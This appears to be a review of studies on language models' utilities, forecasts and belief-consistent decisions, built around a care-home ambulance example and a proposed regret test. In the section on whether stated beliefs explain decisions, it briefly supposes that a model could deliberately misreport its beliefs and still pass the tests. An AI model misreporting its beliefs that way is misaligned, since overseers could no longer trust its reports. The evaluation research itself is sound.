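Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, although *Utility Engineering* would suggest that the larger model should do better. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models to imitate larger ones makes the small models' values more coherent.

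When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher one 99.0 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. The answers also followed regular patterns. Across the 16 model configurations, a curve that never reverses direction fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. For about 95 per cent of ladders, a simple formula using the step number and the comparison statement did better than chance at predicting choices left out of the fitting, even after correction for the number of tests.

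Utilities can predict over 90 per cent of choices among fixed outcomes even though so many ladders fail, because *Utility Engineering* fits each outcome's utility to the model's choices about that outcome. Many of the test pairs are also easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid, and a ranking can predict those even if it puts close neighbours in the wrong order. Ladders consist entirely of close neighbours, and the original fit doesn't test whether a slightly better version of an outcome would get a slightly higher utility.

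The pass mark is also strict, because a curve fails if any one of its six steps is a fall. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the order, 74 per cent of curves would pass. If the chance were 86 per cent, about 40 per cent would pass. These pass rates are close to those of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning and GPT-5.4 without it, respectively. The models therefore get most single steps right, but a decision as close as the one about the ambulance can depend on a single step.

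Some of the falls in win rate are compatible with a utility function. In the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, outcomes can differ in noise as well as in average utility. Suppose step 4 beats a comparison statement by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference. It wins 84 per cent of the time. If step 5 beats the same statement by 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2, it wins only 73 per cent of the time despite its higher utility. No utility function fits when the win rate falls from above one half to below it, because the language model then prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the statement, and the statement to step 5. The strict test does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

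Coherence also seems to vary by subject. With reasoning, an average of 89 per cent of curves about life and species kept their order, compared with 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But only four ladders covered life and species and only three covered personal freedom, so a few badly built ones could account for much of the difference.

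### Would a model work harder for what it prefers?

We expect preferences to show up in what someone does, not only in answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this in language models by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the question is still hypothetical.

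In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferred outcomes affect how well a model works. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: people of different religions, people of different countries, animal species and government policies. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models that weren't told about the prizes judged which of the two pieces was better.

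| What the researchers compared | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The result for high-utility prizes is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed the difference. The effect was no larger for pairs with a larger gap in utility. Letting the models reason made no difference on the essay task, the only task where the researchers tried it.

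An expected-utility maximiser might also behave this way. Most of the low-ranked prizes also saved lives, so a maximiser that loses nothing by trying harder should do its best for either prize. But it should then write better when lives are at stake than when the prompt offers no prize, and even a prize of 1,000 human lives did not improve the writing. A model might also regard the sponsor as fictional and so have no reason to try harder. Harmful prizes in the same kind of competition did lower the quality, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to resist, so that effect may have little to do with utility.

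Zhou and Ackerman conclude that utilities found by forced choice don't act as incentives, and that odd or unpleasant preferences of this kind aren't necessarily a safety problem. Their evidence supports this for writing quality, but it doesn't show that the preferences never matter. They cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and some of their refusals. Deciding whether to call an ambulance is more like giving advice than like putting effort into an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

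### Attitudes to risk

Money lotteries allow a more exact test, because the amounts and chances are known. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models thousands of choices between lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer an even chance of $100 or $200, and the other a 60 per cent chance of $120 and a 40 per cent chance of $140. They tried many families of utility functions for each model and kept the one that best predicted its choices on new questions. The best function predicted choices well for the two models with instruction training (94 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), but it predicted only 60 to 75 per cent of choices for the other four.

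Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier studies interpreted a utility function without first checking that it fitted the model's choices. A curve that predicts 60 per cent of those choices is weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk, even if its shape is sensible. Even the 94 per cent isn't clear evidence for expected utility, because the function that fitted best there, Epstein–Zin utility, combines all the outcomes of a lottery at once instead of giving each prize its own utility.

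The attitudes also change easily with the prompt. On a 13-question personal-finance test of risk tolerance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7, which counts as average. It scored 44.6 with a prompt that encouraged risk-taking and 15.9 with a cautious prompt. A designer who measured the model's risk attitude would have to measure it again after editing the prompt.

### Her preferences or the model's?

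None of these experiments tests whether a model can estimate what is best for a particular resident. Helzner separates two ways to assess a decision-maker: whether its choices agree with each other, and whether they agree with an outside answer key. A model can do well on either one and badly on the other. A perfectly consistent model that gives the needless trip a utility of 0.95 will call an ambulance for the woman who dreads hospitals, although her own utility of 0.82 for the trip favours waiting. Another model might give inconsistent answers about its own preferences and still predict hers accurately, because that is a different task.

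Engineers can also train a model to follow someone else's utilities. Wang and colleagues used a chosen utility function to generate choices between lotteries, then trained models to make the same choices. The function could come from a survey of the person the model will act for. This training worked more reliably than describing the desired attitude or giving examples in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The citizens were language models with profiles drawn from US census data, so the experiment shows that training can transfer a set of preferences, but not that real citizens hold them.

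Consistency still matters when a model estimates a resident's utilities. If the model rates an hour's hospital visit with her daughter below a night alone on a trolley, and she would clearly prefer the visit, at least one estimate is wrong. A care home could run the ladder test on such estimates before asking her anything. The test would catch estimates in the wrong order, but it would miss a model that overestimated the utility of every trip by 0.1.

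## Can language models estimate expected utility for situations described in words?

A nurse might report that an 84-year-old resident is on the floor by her bed, can't put weight on her left leg and doesn't want to go to hospital. A designer can give a language model this description and ask whether to call an ambulance or wait. The designer can instead ask the model for the chance of a fracture and the resident's utility for each outcome, then have an ordinary program compute the expected utility of each option. Asking for the decision directly is quicker, but it makes the source of a wrong answer harder to find.

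### An early attempt to split the task

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built a system that splits the task into six steps:

1. A language model lists unknown facts that affect the user's goal, with a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns the words into numbers and rescales them so that they add up to 1 for each fact.
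3. The program samples states by drawing a value for each fact, as if the facts were independent.
4. It pairs every sampled state with every act, and the model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the goal.
5. The program fits utilities to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. It averages each act's utilities over the sampled states and picks the act with the highest average.

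In the ambulance example, the model might rate a fracture "unlikely" and no fracture "likely". Suppose the program turns those words into 0.2 and 0.8, and turns "very unlikely" and "very likely" into 0.05 and 0.95. The threshold for calling is a 1/7 probability of a fracture, so the program would call an ambulance if the model rated a fracture "unlikely" but not if it rated it "very unlikely".

If the only unknown fact is whether there is a fracture, about two in ten sampled states include a fracture. Pairing the states with both acts gives the four outcomes of the original table. Even if the model ranks these outcomes as the resident would, the fitted utilities might be evenly spaced, with 1 for the quiet night, 2/3 for the needless trip, 1/3 for the fracture with an ambulance and 0 for the fracture left until morning. Calling scores 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.6 and waiting scores 0.8, so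 the program waits, although calling has the higher expected utility under the resident's own utilities. A designer could avoid this by having the model predict the resident's standard-gamble answers instead of ranking the outcomes.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of decisions. In the farming test, it had to choose which fruit to plant, using a US government report from September 2021 and that year's prices and yields in California. The right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. Each of the 120 problems offered a different set of two or more fruits, drawn from seven. In the stock test, the system received 24 months of prices and had to choose which of up to seven stocks would gain most in December 2023.

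The researchers compared DeLLMa with three simpler methods that used the same language model: asking for a decision directly, asking several times and taking the majority answer, and asking the model to consider the unknown facts and their probabilities before deciding. DeLLMa improved accuracy by up to 40 per cent. With its best settings, it was correct in 73.3 per cent of the farming problems and 64.2 per cent of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, was correct in 33.3 and 35.0 per cent when asked directly. Random guessing would score about 30 per cent on the 120 farming problems.

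These gains look less impressive because all the farming problems share one year's results. Someone who knew only which of the seven fruits would do best, and guessed whenever it wasn't an option, would score about 69 per cent. The stock test also depends on a single month.

The probabilities also mattered little. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, accuracy in the farming test fell only from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, or two problems out of 120. With Claude 3 it fell from 40.8 to 32.5 per cent. At least for GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to have come from comparing imagined cases, not from judging how likely they were. All these models are now several generations old, and the results don't show how much a current model would gain from the same steps.

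### How good are the probabilities?

The best-known test of language models' forecasts is ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it has "market" questions, which come from prediction markets where people bet on events, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have memorised them. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

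The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, the institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up.

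"Probably" is the right word, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newest models answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it admits that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the claim is based on a preliminary leaderboard. Elsewhere, superforecasters ranked first overall and led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point about different questions is sound. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that chance or leakage could explain the parity claimed earlier. Leakage means that the answer reaches the model through its training data or a search.

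A more serious worry for a care home is that models receive the current market price with each market question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. Copying a good price is sensible, but a care home has no market price for the chance that a resident will break a hip.

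Models also seem to overestimate the chance of rare events. An ordinary forecasting test can hardly measure this, because rare events seldom happen during the test. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated cities based on the game SimCity. The researchers paused 15 cities at two points each and replayed the future 1,000 times from each point, which gave them a close estimate of the chance of every plane crash or fire. On 940 questions about rare events, the true chance averaged 1.5 per cent, while the average forecasts of the 24 models ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. Every model did worse than a constant answer of 5 per cent. More capable models overestimated less. The researchers had set the models to reason as little as possible, so longer reasoning might improve the forecasts.

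An error of this size would change what the care-home machine does. If a model estimated the chance of a fracture after an ordinary fall at 15 per cent, instead of about 2 per cent, the machine would call an ambulance after every such fall.

### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

Splitting the task assumes that the probability a model states is the one it would act on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), without assuming anything about the model's utilities. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a decision in another, where the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The test covered four medical tasks, including heart disease and diabetes, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

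Their first condition is that the stated probability should contain all the model's information about the patient's state. Suppose a model gives every resident in two groups a 20 per cent chance of a fracture, but calls an ambulance only for the first group. If fractures turn out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions drew on information that its probabilities left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 (with high or minimal reasoning) and DeepSeek R1. Rounding may remove some of the missing information, since a model that writes "20 per cent" could be acting on an estimate closer to 23.

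The second condition is that a higher stated probability of disease should move the model towards acts that are better if the disease is present. The choices clearly met this condition in nine of the 16 combinations, and the evidence was compatible with it in six. In the remaining one, Llama on childhood fevers, the choices moved the wrong way. Passing both tests shows only that the choices could have come from a near-rational agent who held the stated belief, so a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

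Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a model might put the chance of a fracture at 50 per cent if the resident can't stand and 5 per cent if she can, and the chance that she can't stand at one in three. Its overall probability of a fracture should then be 20 per cent. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably do well on this one.

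Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the idea that any single answer is a noisy sign of an underlying belief. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whom to test for kidney disease, finding the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting which version of a social science experiment gave the higher average result. They put 16 questions about each case to nine models. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. Many of the decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the ambulance versions would be:

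- Call if the chance of a fracture is above 20 per cent.
- Call or wait, given that a missed fracture is four times as bad as a needless call.
- Take or refuse a bet that wins four points if there is a fracture and loses one if there isn't.

The researchers then looked for one hidden number per case, z, that would predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula is

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ ln [z / (1 − z)]

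where αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that question and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of this improvement over guessing.

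Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the question was posed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its results hardly differed between the three forms of the question. This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability is a usable summary of what it will do. It isn't evidence that the probability is right, since a model that always put the resident's chance of a fracture at 0.1 would always wait, which is consistent with its estimate even when the estimate is wrong.

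The belief can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. One line of reasoning might lead to a probability of 0.12 and another to 0.18, on opposite sides of the ambulance threshold. A designer can reduce this variation by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the probabilities.

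### What the decisions imply about utility

Once we have a model's probabilities, we can use its decisions to estimate how it trades off mistakes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same medical tasks and models to estimate the losses from a false alarm (c_FP), a missed disease (c_FN) and a deferral (c_defer). If p is the stated probability of a fracture, calling has an expected loss of c_FP(1 − p), waiting has an expected loss of c_FN × p, and asking a nurse to decide has a loss of c_defer. The researchers assumed noisy rationality, meaning that a model is more likely to choose an act with a lower expected loss, and found the losses that best fitted each model's choices.

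In the ambulance table, a missed fracture has a loss of 6, a needless trip 1, and asking a nurse 0.5. If the probability of a fracture is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 for calling, 1.2 for waiting and 0.5 for asking, so the machine should ask. If nobody is available to ask, it should call.

The researchers also asked the models directly what costs they would use. For each set of costs, the table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the lowest-cost act.

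| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The costs the models reported predicted their behaviour poorly, mostly because the models exaggerated how much worse a missed disease was than a false alarm. The fitted costs predicted it much better, but partly because the models deferred almost every time in some tasks. A very low cost of deferral explains that behaviour, so the good fit in those tasks is little evidence that the models weighed their options.

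The last column shows that a model decides more consistently when it sees its probability written down, which seems to favour splitting the task, but the written probability also changed the penalties implied by the models' decisions. With a number in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferral now carried a larger penalty. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities, the improvement they had predicted from better beliefs alone correlated slightly negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26). After they allowed for the change in penalties, the correlation was 0.75.

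Telling a model how bad each kind of error is usually moved its choices in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. A care home that writes "a missed fracture is six times as bad as a needless trip" in the prompt therefore can't count on the model to use a threshold of 1/7. It is safer to take the probability from the model and have a program weigh the errors.

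### Accepting and declining work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies decisions where the uncertain fact is the model's own ability. The researchers offered models contracts to write short computer programs, with a $1 payment for a correct program and a $1 penalty for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It received nine contracts in a row and could see how the earlier ones had turned out. Half the tasks were chosen to be within the models' abilities, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

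All the models were overconfident, and they still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures. Some learned to decline contracts anyway. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them and its profits had risen, while GPT-4.1 still accepted too many and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were consistent with their own estimates. They nearly always accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, and declined when it was below.

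Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to work out each model's utility for money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the model's profit so far. If the threshold is 0.7 when w is 0, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense.

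The researchers conclude that the models are approximately rational and suffer mainly from poor estimates. The thresholds support this, but less strongly than they appear to. The models gave the chance and the decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep them consistent. The instructions also told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so some of the apparent risk aversion may come from following that instruction. Every fitted utility function rose with profit, as a rational agent's should, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1.

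The cautious thresholds also hid some of the overconfidence. A model that overestimates its chances but accepts only when the estimate is high can still earn a good profit, because the two errors partly cancel. If a designer later corrected only the estimates, the model would decline too often.

### Scoring answers about what hasn't happened

If a model gives a resident a 20 per cent chance of a fracture and her X-ray is clear, we learn almost nothing about whether 20 per cent was right. If the machine waits, we also never find out how she would have fared if it had called an ambulance. An invented resident has no X-ray, and the right answer for her depends on which real residents the description stands for, so two doctors who work in different care homes could reasonably give different figures. Researchers therefore test models on substitute problems that do have answers.

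Simulators provide the most complete answers. Besides the city, Lee and colleagues used a strategy game and a simulated epidemic, and asked how forecasts should change when something else changes. In the strategy game, they told the models one true fact about the future and then repeated a question. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

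For the epidemic, the researchers asked the models what would happen if a quarter, half or nine tenths of the population received a vaccine. This is a question about an intervention, like E[U | do(call)], and a simulator can answer it by replaying the same epidemic with and without the vaccine. All 23 models they scored beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used the same written report, so most models failed to use information they were given.

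Even a perfect score in a simulator would not show that the skill carries over to real situations. The models set the upper end of their forecasts too low in the strategy game, and this weakness did carry over to historical records of measles in the United States. At 20 weeks ahead, the number of measles cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82 per cent of the time, when it should have done so at most 25 per cent. The simulators' answers are based on full knowledge of the simulated world, while the models saw only a summary, so some of their error was unavoidable.

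Experiments on people come closer to real decisions, and random assignment removes confounding. In 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder took their third set of cases from this work. In these cases, the model has to predict which of two conditions in a survey experiment gave the higher average. A model could do this well without being able to predict the size of the difference or how a particular person would respond. Opinion surveys also provide little evidence about outcomes such as broken hips. The experiments have to be new or unpublished, because the model's training data may include the results of older ones.

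Models can be tested on forecasts of real events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have read the answers. But these forecasts take weeks or months to resolve, and each question has only one outcome. They also can't test what a model predicts for an act that nobody takes. A forecast of what happens "if staff call an ambulance" can be checked only when staff call one, which they do more often for residents with fractures.

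None of the three substitutes tests the utilities. A model could forecast every fracture correctly and still estimate wrongly how much this woman dreads hospitals. Only her own answers, or those of residents like her, can check that estimate.

### A test for the care home

A developer could combine these methods in one test. A simulator of falls, or records from a randomised trial if one exists, would provide the chance of a fracture for each written scenario. Residents' standard-gamble answers supply the utilities. The model reads each scenario and gives a probability, the utilities and a verdict. The developer then changes one thing at a time, as in this table.

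| Version | Expected utility of calling | Expected utility of waiting | Regret of the worse act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Same facts in different words | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a fracture lowered to 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a fracture raised to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Utility of the needless trip lowered to 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.84 | 0.024 |

Regret is the expected utility of the best act minus that of the act the model chose, calculated with the correct numbers. It is a better measure than the percentage of right verdicts, because waiting when a fracture is almost certain loses as much expected utility as thirteen wrong decisions in the original case. A machine that always called would have an average regret of about 0.011 over these five versions, so a model is worth using only if its average regret is lower.

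Rewording the description should not change any of the numbers. Adding a sentence about a bad hospital stay years ago should lower the utility of the trip but not the chance of a fracture, while adding one about her leg should change the chance of a fracture but not the utility of the trip. To find the source of an error, the developer can calculate expected utility first with the model's probability and the correct utilities, then with the correct probability and the model's utilities. An ordinary program should do these calculations, since a probability in the prompt can change the model's trade-offs.

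A model can have zero regret even when its probabilities and utilities are wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a fracture and a utility of 0.8 to the needless trip, when the correct values are 0.2 and 0.9. Calling scores 0.80 and waiting 0.76, so the model still correctly chooses to call. The developer should score the probabilities and utilities as well as the decisions.

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure a similar gap in utility for conversation, mathematics and programming. For conversation they have no correct answer, so they approximate the best possible replies with those of a stronger model. For mathematics they count every wrong answer as lost utility, which mixes irrationality with inability. A test with known probabilities and utilities doesn't need the approximation, and the swaps above help separate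 irrationality from inability.

Their analysis helps in planning the size of the test. Asking the same question more often reduces only the noise in that answer, while adding new scenarios reduces every source of random error. Their bound implies that the developer would need about 4,600 scenarios to be 95 per cent sure that the average regret is within 0.04 of its true value, however often the model answers each one. The bound allows for the worst possible spread of results, so fewer may be enough. If regret has a standard deviation of 0.1 between scenarios, 100 independent scenarios give a standard error of 0.01. The scenarios must be independent because a hundred rewordings of one fall would have the same weakness as the farming test, in which 120 problems depended on a single year's harvest.
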